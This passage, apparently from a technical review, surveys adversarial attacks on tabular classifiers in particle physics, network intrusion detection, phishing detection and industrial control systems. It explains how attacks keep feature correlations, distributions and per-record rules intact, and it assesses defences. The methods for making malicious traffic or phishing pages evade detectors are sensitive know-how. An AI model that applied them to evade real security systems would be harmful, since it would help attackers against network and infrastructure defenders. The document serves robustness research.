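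The paper also uses RDSA to improve models. It proposes that a network trained on shuffled records with their original labels will learn to rely more on correlations, since the marginal distributions no longer help it tell the classes apart. To test this, the experiments cut each training set to between 0.5% and 25% of its size, then doubled what was left by adding altered or synthetic records. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

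| Task | Features | Features open to shuffling | Effect on AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jets of particles | 87 | 87 | Better |
| Intensive-care deaths | 153 | 33 | Better |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 560 | Better in some settings |
| Human activity | 561 | 548 | Better in some settings |
| Invisible Higgs decays | 8 | 8 | Mostly worse |
| Rain in Australia | 21 | 9 | Mostly worse |

Almost every augmentation method in the comparison worsened performance on the last two tasks. On the digit and activity tasks, RDSA beat CTGAN and TVAE, two neural networks that generate synthetic table rows. But LowProFool did about as well as RDSA on those tasks and better on intensive-care deaths, although it changes the marginal distributions a lot. So the gains may come from training on difficult examples in general rather than from anything specific to correlations.

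### Limiting both changes

Bechtle and colleagues built CONSERVAttack, an attack designed to pass both checks. It works on a whole dataset at once, so that a change to one event (one recorded collision) can offset a change to another. If one event's value rises from 0.3 to 0.4 and another's falls from 0.4 to 0.3, the feature's distribution does not change. They note that distributionally robust optimisation also considers changes to whole datasets, but that its worst cases could easily fail the checks physicists use.

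Like PGD, the attack moves each feature in the direction given by the sign of the gradient, but it generates a list of candidate steps in that direction instead of taking a step of fixed size. In the main test on Higgs boson data, the smallest candidate and the spacing between candidates were both 0.0005. The user can instead set a number of candidates to be spread evenly between the feature's current value and its minimum or maximum.

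The attack then works out what each candidate would do to the dataset and chooses the one with the lowest loss:

L = α · D_JS + β · Δ_F

The weights were α = 4 and β = 1 for the Higgs data. This formula has no term for fooling the model because every candidate already moves in a direction that increases the error. A large step can have the lowest score if it refills a bin that earlier changes emptied.

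The attack leaves a feature unchanged if every candidate would exceed a limit on either measure. For the Higgs data, the limits were 0.006 for the Jensen-Shannon distance and 0.0002 for the correlation matrix. These limits apply to each change, not to the total. A thousand changes of 0.0002 can add up to 0.2, and the attack makes ten passes over the events and their features. By default, later passes skip events that already fool the model, although these events still count in the statistics. The user can instead include them so that the attack searches for less conspicuous versions.

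Checking so many candidates would be very slow if each one required new statistics for the whole dataset. For the histogram, the attack only has to take one event out of the old bin and put it into the new one. For the correlations, it updates the feature's mean and variance and its covariance with each other feature. If a value in feature j changes by Δ, the new covariance with feature k is:

new covariance = old covariance + Δ · (x_k − mean of k) / (n − 1)

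Here x_k is the same event's value in feature k, and n is the number of events. The paper's formula also multiplies the update by 1 − 1/n, a negligible difference for large n. With 30 features and 150,000 events, a full recalculation takes on the order of 135 million operations, and the update takes about 30.

The same formula explains why the attack needs a lot of data. Suppose an event lies 2 units above the mean of feature k, and the attack raises its value in feature j by 0.1. The covariance rises by 0.002 with 100 events but by only 0.0000013 with 150,000, so the attack can make many more changes to the larger dataset before the total becomes noticeable. Bechtle and colleagues also warn that the method needs continuous or nearly continuous features, which makes it a poor fit for the many tabular datasets made up mostly of categories.

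### Results on simulated collisions

In the Higgs task, which comes from a 2014 machine-learning competition, a model must separate events that produced a Higgs boson from background events. In the other task, a model must determine whether a jet, a narrow spray of particles, came from a pair of top quarks or a pair of W bosons. The jet task has 87 features, which describe the momentum and direction of up to 30 particles. For each task, Bechtle and colleagues trained ten small neural networks from different random starting points and attacked each of them.

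| Task | Features | Fooling ratio | Jensen-Shannon distance | Δ_F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs | 30 | 0.89 | below 0.02 in nine of ten runs | below 0.2 |
| Jets | 87 | 0.675 | 0.045 | 0.182 |

Physicists usually compare simulation with real data in a control region, where they expect mostly background, and then apply the classifier in a signal region. A variant of the attack split the Higgs events into these regions at a threshold on a reconstructed mass, limited the changes in the control region, and allowed large changes elsewhere. The fooling ratio was close to 1 in the signal region, noticeably lower in the control region, and nearly 0.8 overall. In the control region, the Jensen-Shannon distance was about 0.05 and Δ_F was about 0.09.

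The variant's overall ratio was lower than the original 0.89, even though many events had no limits. This is because the control region had to balance by itself, with fewer events, whereas in the original attack changes in one region could offset changes in the other.

In a two-dimensional toy example, signal events form a round cloud at the origin and background events form a ring around it. In both classes, the two coordinates have no linear correlation. The attack altered only background events, and its fooling ratio was 0.354. Most of the events it moved into the centre came from near the coordinate axes, where one coordinate is already near zero and only the other needs a large change. The marginal distributions changed visibly but kept their two-peaked shape. Bechtle and colleagues attribute the low fooling ratio and the visible changes to having only two features to spread the changes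 over.

### Whether the changes are within statistical uncertainty

Bechtle and colleagues write that the attack keeps marginal distributions and correlations well within their expected statistical uncertainties. They base this on visual inspection and acknowledge that neither measure has a set threshold for statistical significance. A rough calculation supports the claim for the marginal distributions on the Higgs task, but not for the correlations on either task.

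Let d be the number of features and r the typical size of the original correlations (their root mean square). The typical change per correlation is then:

typical change = Δ_F · √( r² + 1/(d − 1) )

In the earlier example with two features, this gives 0.078 · √(0.64 + 1) = 0.1, which is correct. The result is smallest when r is 0, so Δ_F / √(d − 1) is a lower limit that doesn't require knowing the original correlations. The sampling error of a correlation is about 1/√n, or somewhat less if the correlation is strong. In the table, n is the size of each model's training set.

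| Task | Δ_F | Typical change, at least | Events | Sampling error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs | 0.2 | 0.037 | 150,000 | 0.0026 | 14 |
| Jets | 0.182 | 0.020 | 280,000 | 0.0019 | 10 |

The Higgs row uses the ceiling of 0.2 for Δ_F, but half that value would still give a typical change seven times the sampling error. The sampling error would match or exceed a typical change only in samples of fewer than about 730 events for the Higgs task and 2,600 for the jet task. Some searches for rare processes have that few real events to compare with the simulation. Even then, a test that combined all 435 correlations in the Higgs data could detect a shift too small to see in any one of them.

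The marginal distributions on the Higgs task pass more easily. Two independent samples of n events each, sorted into K well-filled bins, differ by chance by a Jensen-Shannon distance of about √((K − 1) / 4n). With the attack's 200 bins and 150,000 events, this chance distance is 0.018, close to the distances reported. For the jets, with 280,000 events, it is 0.013, and the attack's average of 0.045 is more than three times as large. Chance would produce a distance of 0.045 between samples of about 25,000 events each.

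Real analyses also allow for known systematic errors, such as imperfect detector calibration, which can be larger than sampling error. An attack could fairly make changes within that margin too. The paper doesn't quantify the margin, however, so the 0.89 is better read as the fooling ratio for changes that look small on a plot.

*Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics* (Flek, Jungs and colleagues, 2026), published two months later by a team with many of the same members, allowed each feature to move by at most three times its measurement uncertainty. In the test on top-quark pairs, the uncertainty was 2% of a particle's momentum and 0.1% of an angle. Penalties in the attack's objective discouraged large moves and visible changes to the marginal distributions. The fooling ratio was only 2–3%. The next table shows the AUROC of three classifiers before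 and after the attack.

| Classifier | Task | Clean | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, 12 features | Top-quark pairs or W pairs | 0.842 | 0.815 |
| Graph network | Quark jets or gluon jets | 0.704 | 0.692 |
| Transformer | Missing energy above a threshold | 0.668 | 0.658 |

Flek and colleagues also used a much harder test of realism, training a second network, identical in design to the first, to tell clean events from altered ones. For the plain network, this second network's AUROC was 0.495, no better than guessing, though a larger network might still find a difference. Flek and colleagues comment that attacks without such limits may exploit changes that real detectors and simulations would never produce, so it is unclear whether the resulting fooling ratios reflect errors in a measurement.

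The tasks differ, so the gap between 0.89 and 0.03 isn't a clean comparison of the two kinds of limit, but it is large enough to suggest that most of CONSERVAttack's success depends on moving events further than a well-measured detector would. Bechtle and colleagues proposed the fooling ratio as an upper bound on simulation error. It could be too low, because a better search might find more changes that pass the checks, or it could overstate the error, because a real flaw in the simulation need not move events in the worst possible direction.

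An attack can also account for correlations one event at a time. *MiniFool* (Flek, Janik and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack for neutrino data that penalizes the sum of squared changes to an event, each divided by the squared uncertainty of that feature. Flek, Janik and colleagues note that a covariance matrix can extend this penalty to correlated features. If the errors of two features have a correlation of 0.8, the penalty is 1.1 for raising both by one unit of uncertainty and 10 for raising one and lowering the other by the same amount. The extended penalty discourages changes to a single event that go against the correlation, but it doesn't stop the whole dataset from drifting in one direction.

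### Transfer and defences

A flaw in a simulation can't depend on the weights of a network trained later, so Bechtle and colleagues also tested whether adversarial events made for one network fool others with the same design but different random starting weights. On the Higgs task, the average fooling ratio was about 70%. This average includes each network's results on the events made for it. If the fooling ratio in those cases was 89%, as in the main test, the ratio on the other networks was about 68%. The attack evidently exploits weaknesses that come from the data or the network design, not only from one training run.

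Bechtle and colleagues then tried adversarial training. For each Higgs network, they generated ten batches of adversarial training events with varied attack settings. After each batch, they trained a new network on the original data and all the batches so far. The average fooling ratio fell from about 0.7 to 0.2, or to 0.15 if they picked the best of the ten networks in each run.

However, the adversarial test events targeted the original networks. A new attack on the retrained networks would probably succeed more often, and past Wasserstein attacks on images suggest that the difference could be large. The 0.15 is also optimistic because the best network was chosen by its test result.

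The second defence was a trained adversarial detector. An adversarial event then counted as a success only if it fooled both the classifier and the detector. On the Higgs task, the detector reduced the fooling ratio to between 0.05 and 0.08. It was tested on adversarial events from other runs, so it hadn't just learned the changes aimed at one network. But the attack wasn't designed to evade the detector, and one that was might succeed more often.

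In the donut example, the detector caught 56.8% of the adversarial events, which cut the fooling ratio from 0.354 to 0.153, but it also rejected 21.2% of the clean events. Many adversarial events lay in the middle of the signal cloud, where no detector could remove them without also removing real signal. Clean and adversarial events can differ in more ways when there are 30 or 87 features.

The adversarial events pass a visual comparison of marginal distributions and correlations, but a small detector network can still recognise most of them. They must therefore differ from clean events in their joint distribution, the distribution of all features together.

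Across ten jet detectors, more clean events were flagged as adversarial two, three or four times than chance would predict if every event were equally likely to be flagged. Bechtle and colleagues conclude that some simulated events share properties with adversarial ones. The repeated flags are limited evidence for this, because some examples are harder than others for any classifier and will be misclassified repeatedly.

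Bechtle and colleagues also tested the jet detectors on real collisions that the CMS experiment at CERN recorded in 2012. The detectors were trained only on simulated events, but they accepted real events almost as often as simulated ones. Even at strict thresholds, they accepted about 80% of both. The results for real events varied more between detectors. Classifiers often do worse on real data than on simulations, and the team concludes that adversarial-looking events alone probably can't explain this. But the detectors could recognise only the kind of change that this attack makes, so the simulation may still be wrong in other ways.

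Adversarial events also helped a little as extra training data. When Bechtle and colleagues cut the Higgs training set from about 150,000 events to 5,000 and added adversarial versions of those events, the AUROC on clean test data rose by about one percentage point, with an increase in all ten runs. Cutting the training set further is not an easy way to increase the benefit, because the attack needs enough events to balance its changes.

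### Dependence that correlations miss

An attack could preserve every marginal distribution and every correlation and still produce impossible records. Suppose feature X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and feature Y always equals X². Y is then 1 in two-thirds of records and 0 in the rest. X and Y have zero correlation because Y is the same when X is −1 as when X is 1.

If an attack now redraws Y independently of X, with the same probabilities, both marginal distributions stay the same and the correlation is still zero, so D_JS and Δ_F are both 0. But X = 0 now occurs with Y = 1 in 2/9 of the records, and X = ±1 occurs with Y = 0 in another 2/9, so 4/9 of the records break the rule that Y = X².

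The Higgs data contain similar rules. Some features are direct measurements, and others are calculated from them, such as the ratio of two particles' momenta. CONSERVAttack changes each feature separately, and nothing in its method keeps the ratio equal to one momentum divided by the other. An altered event could break this rule while the dataset as a whole still looked normal.

Bechtle and colleagues also tried a version of the attack that preserves distance correlation, which is zero only if two features are completely independent. Chaudhuri and Hu (2018), in *A fast algorithm for computing distance correlation*, give a formula based on the distances between every pair of records. Let a_ij be the distance between records i and j in the first feature, and b_ij the distance in the second. Let a_i and b_i be the sums of record i's distances to all the others, and A and B the sums of all the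 a_i and b_i. The squared distance covariance is:

V²(X, Y) = Σ_ij a_ij · b_ij / n² − 2 Σ_i a_i · b_i / n³ + A · B / n⁴

Dividing the squared distance covariance by √( V²(X, X) · V²(Y, Y) ) gives the squared distance correlation. For Y = X², the squared distance covariance is 4/9 − 20/27 + 32/81 = 8/81, and the distance correlation is 0.56. It falls to 0 when the attack makes Y independent of X, so an attack that had to preserve the distance correlation could not make this change.

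The drawback of distance correlations is that they are slow to compute. Calculating them directly for d features over n events takes on the order of d² · n² operations, and Bechtle and colleagues repeated the whole calculation for every candidate step. This limited them to 2,500 adversarial events for training the detector and 1,000 for testing. They write that they know of no incremental update like the one for Pearson correlations.

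Much of this computation seems avoidable. Huo and Székely (2014), in *Fast Computing for Distance Covariance*, had already reduced the work for a pair of features from about n² steps to about n · log n, and Chaudhuri and Hu later made it faster by sorting. On 16,384 records, their method took 0.024 seconds for one pair, compared with 9.5 seconds for the direct calculation. If one event's value changes in one feature, only that event's distances to the others change, so the attack could also keep the sums in memory and correct them in about n steps for each affected pair. With 30 features, a single change affects 29 of the 435 pairs.

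The distance-correlation attack fooled noticeably fewer events than the ordinary version. Part of the drop came from the small number of events, so Bechtle and colleagues also ran the ordinary attack on an equally small sample. It still had a substantially higher fooling ratio, which they attribute to the stricter constraint. But the two attacks had different limits on each single change. For the test events, the distance-correlation attack had limits of 0.00015 on the correlation matrix and 0.01 on the Jensen-Shannon distance, while the ordinary attack had limits of 0.002 and 0.02. Some of the difference in fooling ratio may therefore come from these limits.

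Preserving distance correlation did not make the adversarial events harder to detect. Over five runs, detectors trained on the two kinds of events had almost the same AUROC. Both were trained on so few events that they performed worse than the earlier detectors and missed more successful adversarial events. Bechtle and colleagues conclude that the ordinary attack doesn't rely only on nonlinear relationships between features.

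Distance correlation can also miss dependencies among three or more features when an attack applies it only to pairs. Take two fair coin tosses and a third feature that is 1 if the tosses differ and 0 if they match. Any two of the three features are independent, so every pairwise distance correlation is zero. Making all three features independent keeps these correlations at zero but gives half of the records the wrong value in the third feature. A detector that uses all the features together can learn such a rule, which may be why the stricter constraint gave so little protection.

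Correlations of either kind also have no direction. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Ripple Perturbations Through Structure*, argue that this leads attacks on tabular data to produce records that are statistically likely but inconsistent. For instance, a person's income determines their tax bracket, not the other way around. Their attack learns which features depend on which, then adjusts the dependent features whenever it changes the feature they depend on. Raising someone's income also adjusts their tax bracket, as far as the learned model has captured the link.

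## Rules that must hold within each record

A record constraint applies to each record separately, unlike a correlation, which describes a whole dataset and so can't be broken by a single record. For example, a flow's total bytes must equal its number of packets times its mean packet size. If an attack raises the total in the earlier flow from 5,000 to 5,500 bytes but leaves the 10 packets and the mean of 500 bytes unchanged, the record becomes impossible.

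The dataset's correlations hardly change. Suppose the dataset has 10,000 flows whose byte counts have a standard deviation of 20,000, and the altered flow is within one standard deviation of the mean in every feature. The extra 500 bytes then change each correlation by at most about 0.000005. Multiplying all the byte counts by 1.1 would break the rule in all 10,000 flows without changing any correlation, because correlations don't depend on a feature's scale.

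*A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS* (2024) describes a scheme by Alhussien and colleagues with four types of constraint on network attacks, covering which features an attacker can change, which values each feature can take, how features depend on each other, and how the data are distributed. Only the last type requires the whole dataset, and the others can mostly be checked one record at a time.

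### Correlation changes and broken rules

Espindola, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, measured attack success, correlation changes and broken rules together. They used 4,937 records of denial-of-service traffic from UNSW-NB15, a public benchmark, and a small neural network that detected 4,788 of them. The two attacks were PGD and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient once and moves every feature in the direction of the gradient's sign. The attacks changed timing features, volume features (bytes and packet lengths) or both. The limit on each feature's change varied from 0.00001 to 0.1 of that feature's range in the training data.

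The team wrote eight checks. Three require that two fields recording the same byte total agree, and one requires the variance of packet length to equal the square of the standard deviation. Another three require a mean length to lie between the minimum and the maximum. The last requires a flow with no return packets to have zeros in its return-direction features. Every clean record passed the checks that applied to it.

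The table shows the results at the largest limit, 0.1. The correlation change is the average absolute change over all pairs of features, and a strong correlation has an absolute value of at least 0.5.

| Features changed | Attack | Success (%) | Correlation change | Strong correlations reversed, of 219 | Successes that broke a rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | FGSM | 61.45 | 0.200 | 66 | 2.0 |
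| Timing | PGD | 59.98 | 0.214 | 60 | 56.3 |
| Volume | FGSM | 72.41 | 0.068 | 0 | 98.7 |
| Volume | PGD | 81.35 | 0.063 | 0 | 99.97 |
| Both | FGSM | 60.78 | 0.286 | 65 | 98.5 |
| Both | PGD | 80.85 | 0.267 | 63 | 99.8 |

The volume attacks disturbed feature correlations the least, but only one of the 3,895 records that fooled the classifier under volume PGD obeyed all the rules. FGSM on timing features reversed 66 strong correlations, yet 98% of its successful records followed every rule.

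Some of this contrast comes from the choice of checks. Seven of the eight concern only bytes and packet lengths, and none tests, for example, whether the mean gap between packets lies between the shortest and the longest. Some of the timing records that passed may therefore be impossible too. The checks are also strict. In a flow of 5,000 bytes, two fields that record the same total can differ by only about 0.05 bytes, so an attack that changes the fields separately will almost always fail the check.

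Higher limits generally led to larger changes in correlation, but they didn't always make the attacks more successful. When FGSM changed both kinds of feature, it fooled the model on fewer records at limits above 0.05. This may be partly an artefact of the search, which tried 30 evenly spaced step sizes up to the limit, so the sizes were further apart when the limit was higher.

Espindola and colleagues also examined traffic whose packets had been altered before the software calculated the flow features. None of the resulting records broke a rule, and no strong correlation reversed. The average correlation change was at most 0.034 at the largest setting. This is expected because the software calculates all the features from the same packets. They couldn't match each new record to its original, so this test has no success rate to compare with the others.

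### Changing linked features together

An attack can also obey the rules throughout its search. Chernikova and Oprea (2019), in *FENCE*, did this by grouping features into families whose members have to change together. Each family has one representative feature. The attack repeats four steps:

1. It finds the feature with the largest gradient among those an attacker could change.
2. If that feature belongs to a family, the attack takes a gradient step on the family's representative. Otherwise it changes the feature alone.
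3. It recalculates the other members of the family with formulas written for that application.
4. If the record is now too far from the original, it halves the representative's step and recalculates until the record is within the limit.

In the earlier example, raising the bytes to 5,500 would also raise the mean to 550.

The first test used CTU-13, a public dataset of botnet traffic recorded at a Czech university. Each record summarised one computer's traffic over a minute, with a set of features for each of 17 network ports. The attacker could only add traffic, so that the botnet would keep working. At an L2 distance of 16, the attack fooled the classifier 99% of the time, and one example needed only 12 extra connections.

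The second test used a company's private data on the web domains its computers contacted. The classifier had 89 features, and an attacker could change 31 of them. Chernikova and Oprea used 412 malicious domains and an L2 distance of 20 to compare FENCE with an attack that Carlini and Wagner had designed for images.

| Attack | Success (%) | Obeys the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 98 | No |
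| The same attack, with dependent features corrected afterwards | 0.5 (2 of 412) | Yes |
| FENCE, with features chosen at random | 91.7 | Yes |
| FENCE | 98.3 | Yes |

In one invalid record, a single computer made 233.56 connections to a domain, but the average per computer was 59.94. Correcting such errors afterwards overwrote most of the changes that had fooled the classifier. FENCE found different changes that fooled the classifier and kept the records consistent. Even choosing features at random succeeded 91.7% of the time, so at this distance the classifier was vulnerable to many consistent changes.

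A change can obey the formulas and still be impractical. One FENCE example raised a domain's registration age from 349 to 3,616. If the unit is days, the attacker would have to wait about nine years. Chernikova and Oprea point out that a user can hold such a feature fixed.

Recent attacks on intrusion detectors use the same idea. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) changes five basic features of a flow (the packets and bytes in each direction, and the duration) and recalculates the features that depend on them. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026) also separates basic features from dependent ones, then projects the change onto an L2 ball.

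A projection like this can break the rules again. Suppose an attack changes a flow from 10 packets, 5,000 bytes and a mean of 500 bytes per packet to 20 packets, 6,000 bytes and a mean of 300. Halving every change gives 15 packets, 5,500 bytes and a mean of 400, but 5,500 bytes over 15 packets is a mean of about 367. Scaling down the changes preserves rules that only add features together, but it usually breaks rules with ratios. FENCE avoids the problem by recalculating the dependent features every time it halves the step.

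In *CPAD*, Ntako Koungni, Siracusa and Doriguzzi-Corin (2025) combine rules with a limit on the distribution. Their attack separates the features an attacker can change from those that must stay fixed to keep the traffic malicious. It repeatedly changes the most influential features, then projects the record back into the region that the constraints and distribution limit allow. They tested it on brute-force, botnet and two kinds of denial-of-service traffic, and report that the altered records evaded a deep neural network while keeping the characteristics of the original attacks.

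### Learning the rules from data

Someone has to write the formulas for a method like FENCE, and the documentation often doesn't contain them. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations* found no explicit formulas for its dataset, CICIDS2018, and had to work them out. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) instead learned rules automatically, using an algorithm by Leslie Valiant.

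The algorithm starts with every possible rule of a certain form and deletes each rule that some record in the data breaks. With two yes/no features, A and B, there are four possible rules, each forbidding one combination. If A and B are both yes in some records and both no in the rest, two rules remain, and together they require A and B to be equal.

This method can't distinguish an impossible combination from one that happens to be missing from the data. If a valid combination occurs once in 10,000 records on average, a dataset of 10,000 records has a 37% chance of not containing it. If it's missing, the algorithm keeps a false rule that forbids it. False rules make a model look safer than it is, because the test rejects attacks that could happen. A single corrupted record can also make the algorithm discard a true rule, which lets impossible records through.

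Another problem is that numerical features must be sorted into a few bins, because the number of possible rules otherwise grows too fast for the algorithm. If 5,000 and 5,500 bytes fall in the same bin, no rule can distinguish the valid flow from the impossible one.

*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) uses a different kind of rule from database research, the denial constraint, which lists conditions that can't all be true of a pair of records. An example for network flows would be that if two flows have the same number of packets, the one with more bytes can't have the smaller mean. The altered flow, with 10 packets, 5,500 bytes and a mean of 500, breaks this rule when compared with a real flow with 10 packets, 5,400 bytes and a mean of 540. If the attack had set the mean to 545, the record would still be impossible, but this comparison wouldn't reveal it. How closely the rule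 approximates the formula therefore depends on which real records are used for comparison.

CaFA works in three stages:

1. A mining program called FastADC finds denial constraints in the training data. It keeps rules with violation rates of up to 1%, so that a few corrupted records can't delete a true rule. CaFA ranks the results and, in the main experiments, keeps 5,000 rules with one comparison record each.
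2. TabPGD, a version of PGD for tables, searches for a record that fools the model. It scales each step to the feature's range, rounds whole-number features and gives each categorical feature exactly one category. An optional extra keeps the number of changed features low.
3. Z3, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical formulas, corrects the record. CaFA lets it change as few features as possible, and never more than half of them.

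Ben-Tov and colleagues tested CaFA on three datasets, about phishing websites, bank customers and people's incomes, with 10 to 13 features each. The table gives results as percentages for plain neural networks, without the optional extra.

| Dataset | Fools the model, before correction | Fools it and obeys the rules, before | Fools the model, after correction | Fools it and obeys the rules, after |
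|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 99.8 | 19.3 | 78.5 | 67.0 |
| Bank | 77.1 | 9.9 | 54.5 | 28.4 |
| Income | 86.6 | 16.3 | 72.6 | 32.5 |

Ordinary PGD fooled the models every time, but at most 4.9% of its records obeyed the rules. That share is lower than Grini and colleagues found for network traffic, where up to 80.3% of records were invalid. Correcting PGD's records with Z3 made many more of them valid, but some no longer fooled the model. The share that both obeyed the rules and fooled the model rose only to between 2.3% and 14.1%.

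Some of the remaining failures are due to the mined rules rather than the attack, because many real records also break these rules. Among real records, 95.4% of phishing records, 88.3% of bank records and 84.7% of income records satisfied all of them. Each rule may be wrong about only a few records, but with 5,000 rules these errors add up.

### How good the mined rules are

A good set of rules accepts real records and rejects impossible ones. To measure rejection, Ben-Tov and colleagues took real bank records that obeyed the mined rules, altered each one to break a rule written by hand, and checked whether the altered record also broke a mined rule.

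| Source of the rules | Number of rules | Real records accepted (%) | Broken records caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's algorithm | 51,000 | 99.1 | 7.9 |
| Denial constraints | 100 | 99.1 | 7.1 |
| Denial constraints | 5,000 | 88.3 | 75.1 |
| Denial constraints | 3.5 million | 14.4 | 100 |

Valiant's algorithm produced 51,000 rules that caught barely more than the best 100 denial constraints. Ben-Tov's team set the algorithm to learn the most permissive rules, as Sheatsley and colleagues had, and found stricter settings too slow to run. At the other extreme, the largest set caught everything but rejected six out of seven real customers.

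Two of the four handwritten rules correctly require that a customer has no recorded outcome from an earlier marketing campaign if and only if nobody contacted them in it. The other two are doubtful. They require students to be single and at most 35 years old, and administrative staff to have a secondary education. But students can marry and administrators can get degrees, and 0.2% of the records break the rule about students. These two rules describe regularities in one bank's data, so a set of mined rules can score well partly by forbidding things that are merely unusual.

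The choice of rules also strongly affects the attack's measured success. On the bank data, CaFA's valid success rate was about 78% with a weak set of rules and about 30% with a much better one. A success rate under mined constraints is hard to interpret without knowing how good the constraints are.

Ben-Tov and colleagues then tried to turn the altered records into working web pages. They took 11 phishing sites that the model had detected and edited their addresses and code by hand to match CaFA's output. For one site, they made the address one character longer, with one fewer digit, and added an email function to code that never runs. The page looked the same and evaded the model. They could successfully alter up to about 55% of the sites.

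In this test, the mined rules gave no improvement over changing as few features as possible. They included the rule that an address can't contain more digits than characters, but not subtler links between the percentages of different kinds of hyperlink. The solver could therefore change a record into one that no web page could match. Keeping most features at their original values avoids many of these errors, because the original record obeys every rule, including those that nobody has found.

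### Correlations in place of physical laws

In industrial plants, the rules include physical laws that are hard to write out in full. *FEVA-ICS* (Ghosh, Meshram and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing intrusion detectors, uses correlations to approximate these laws. Its main black-box attack, CorrShift, alters sensor readings but not the on/off states of pumps and valves.

CorrShift splits the readings into batches, each with 60 consecutive readings in the larger dataset. It picks a sensor and raises all its readings in the batch by 1% of the sensor's range. Every sensor that correlates positively with the chosen one also goes up by 1% of its own range, and every sensor that correlates negatively goes down. The attack tries each sensor as the starting point, queries the detector each time, and keeps the version that causes the most errors. It also clips any reading that leaves the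 valid range.

The tests covered 14 detectors on two datasets, SWaT (from a real water-treatment testbed) and BATADAL (from a simulated water network). Accuracy fell below 1% for eight detectors. The table gives six of the results as percentages.

| Detector | Data | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, altered | Attacks detected, clean | Attacks detected, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | SWaT | 98.5 | 0 | 97.8 | 0 |
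| Convolutional network | SWaT | 99.7 | 0 | 99.1 | 0 |
| Support vector machine | SWaT | 96.0 | 12.1 | 85.1 | 100 |
| Network with smoothing filter | SWaT | 97.8 | 67.4 | 85.4 | 98.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | BATADAL | 78.0 | 3.8 | 55.2 | 37.1 |
| Adversarially trained decision tree | BATADAL | 67.1 | 26.3 | 59.2 | 37.1 |

An accuracy of zero means that the detector missed every attack and raised an alarm on every normal reading. Ghosh and colleagues say the support vector machine kept some robustness, but it flagged every reading, so its accuracy of 12.1% is just the share of attacks in the data. The network with a smoothing filter was more robust, though most of its alarms were false.

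It is unclear how much realism the correlation constraints add. Adding a constant to a sensor's readings doesn't change any correlation within the batch, so the direction of the shift matters only when someone compares batches. The published algorithm also ignores how strong a correlation is, so it treats 0.01 the same as 0.99.

A constant shift also doesn't follow the physics of a water tank. If more water flows in and the outflow stays the same, the level should rise further above its original course with every reading. CorrShift instead makes the level jump at the start of the batch and then rise at the old rate. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that they only approximate the plant's physical relationships, because a full model would be too complex.

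The experiments don't show how much the correlation constraint reduces the success rate, because they include no version of CorrShift that moves the sensors in arbitrary directions. In most cases, CorrShift beat FGSM and PGD attacks built on imitation models. But when the goal was to hide real attacks, those methods were limited to changes of 0.001 on normalised readings, while CorrShift could move each sensor by 1% of its range. CorrShift could also query the real detector during its search.

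### Whether constraints make models more robust

Sheatsley and colleagues argued that constraints on records make a domain naturally more robust than domains without them, such as images. In their tests on network intrusion and phishing data, up to 82% of adversarial examples from standard attacks broke the learned constraints. Correcting the invalid examples with a logic solver raised the model's accuracy under attack by up to 34%.

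In one sense this has to be true, since taking away an attacker's options can never help the attacker. But the size of the benefit depends on the best attack that obeys the rules, and testing with a weak attack makes the benefit look larger than it is. Ben-Tov and colleagues repeated the phishing test with rules from Valiant's algorithm. The original attacks had produced valid, successful examples 60% of the time, while CaFA did so 87.6% of the time. CaFA reached 87.8% on the bank data and 83.2% on the income data.

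These success rates are high partly because the rules are permissive. On the bank data, they caught only 7.9% of broken records. Success rates were lower with 5,000 denial constraints, as shown earlier. Good rules seem to make attacks harder, but stronger attacks may regain some of the lost success.

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) shows how large that difference can be. An earlier attack, CPGD, changed PGD's objective by adding a penalty for breaking the rules. For the flow with 5,500 bytes and a stated mean of 500, the penalty could be 50, the gap between the stated mean and the correct one. CPGD had trouble fooling the model and obeying the rules at the same time. The new version, CAPGD, adjusts its step size as it runs, also tries a random starting point, and after each step recalculates any feature defined by a formula.

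The table shows the percentage accuracy of RLN, a type of neural network. An attack that produced an invalid record counted as a failure.

| Dataset | Clean | CPGD | CAPGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses, 14 rules | 94.4 | 92.8 | 12.6 |
| Credit scoring, nonlinear rules | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.2 |
| Botnet traffic, 360 rules | 97.8 | 97.8 | 97.8 |

On the botnet data, the rules defeated the gradient search, but valid adversarial records still existed. Under CPGD alone, the rules appear to make all three models robust. Under CAPGD, the botnet model still looks safe, and its 360 rules seem to explain why. Simonetto and colleagues also combined CAPGD with a genetic search, which needs no gradients and mutates and recombines candidate records over many generations. The combined attack cut accuracy by up to 96.1 percentage points more than CAPGD alone. A gap that large points to the botnet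 data, where at least one model must have been left with less than 2% accuracy.

Adversarial training on valid records may offer more protection. Chernikova and Oprea trained their domain classifier on adversarial examples from FENCE, which reduced the attack's success rate from 98.3% to 16.5%. Training took 11 passes through the data at about seven hours each. However, they tested the classifier only against the attack used in training.

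## What realism buys against anomaly detectors

A record that obeys every known rule may still be unusual enough for an anomaly detector to flag. Whether a realistic attack avoids detection depends on what the detector compares, and most detectors follow one of three designs.

A single-input detector scores each input separately by how far it departs from normal data. Examples are the autoencoder described earlier and the isolation forest, which splits the data at random values of random features and counts the splits needed to separate a record from all the others. An unusual record needs few splits. Every altered record has to be typical by itself to evade a single-input detector, so an attack that preserves only the dataset's correlations may fail. Record constraints help by ruling out the crudest errors. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), an unconstrained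 attack designed for images produced values as high as 247,739 in a categorical column called State, which a simple range check would catch.

A batch test checks whether a group of recent inputs, taken together, matches normal data. One strange record in a large batch has little effect, but a faint change shared by all the records can reveal the attack. The attacker therefore has to preserve the whole joint distribution.

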